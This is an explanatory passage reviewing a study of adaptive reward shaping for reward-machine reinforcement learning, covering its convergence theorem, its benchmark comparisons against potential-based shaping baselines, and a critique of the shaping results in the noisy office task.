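Kwon and colleagues prove that, with a large enough θ, finitely many updates lead to a reward under which some optimal policy makes the best possible task progress. They define a policy's progress as the closest level to acceptance that it can reach, so a policy that finishes with probability 0.01 counts as having finished. The theorem does not guarantee the highest probability of success or the shortest route. The required θ also depends on unknown quantities, since it must exceed σ/(pγ^(H−1)), where σ is how far the better-progressing policy trails in return, p is the probability of its successful path and H is the episode length. With σ = 0.05, p = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and H = 25, θ must exceed about 6.3.

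#### What the method gains

They compared the method with the reward-machine algorithms of Toro Icarte and colleagues, all of which used potential-based shaping. The tests covered the office, a taxi task, the water world and a simulated running robot, each in a deterministic, a noisy and an infeasible version, with ten runs per method. The adaptive rewards generally led to earlier convergence and higher returns and success rates. Their advantage was largest in the infeasible versions, where evaluation awarded 1 for each subgoal. The baselines' training reward didn't count subgoals there, so this part of the comparison mainly reflects a difference in objectives.

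Kwon and colleagues also gave the baselines a reward of 1 for each intermediate step in the deterministic office and taxi tasks, and every baseline got worse. They suggest that the shaping rewarded the robot for entering violating states, which is consistent with the analysis of initial values above. With three subgoals worth 1 each and a discount factor of 0.9, value iteration gives v(u0) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so an immediate violation earns 2.71 in shaping reward. If the terminal potentials are 0, this does not change the optimal policy, but a network whose value estimates start near 0 has a lot to unlearn.

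In the noisy office, two baselines did better than the adaptive rewards. Kwon and colleagues think their robot got stuck fetching coffee from a nearby machine, which made the rest of its route longer. They call this a suboptimal policy, but an early reward for coffee can make the nearby machine the optimal choice under the adapted reward. Computing the optimal policy for a small noisy office with the final distances would show whether the robot needed more training or a different reward.
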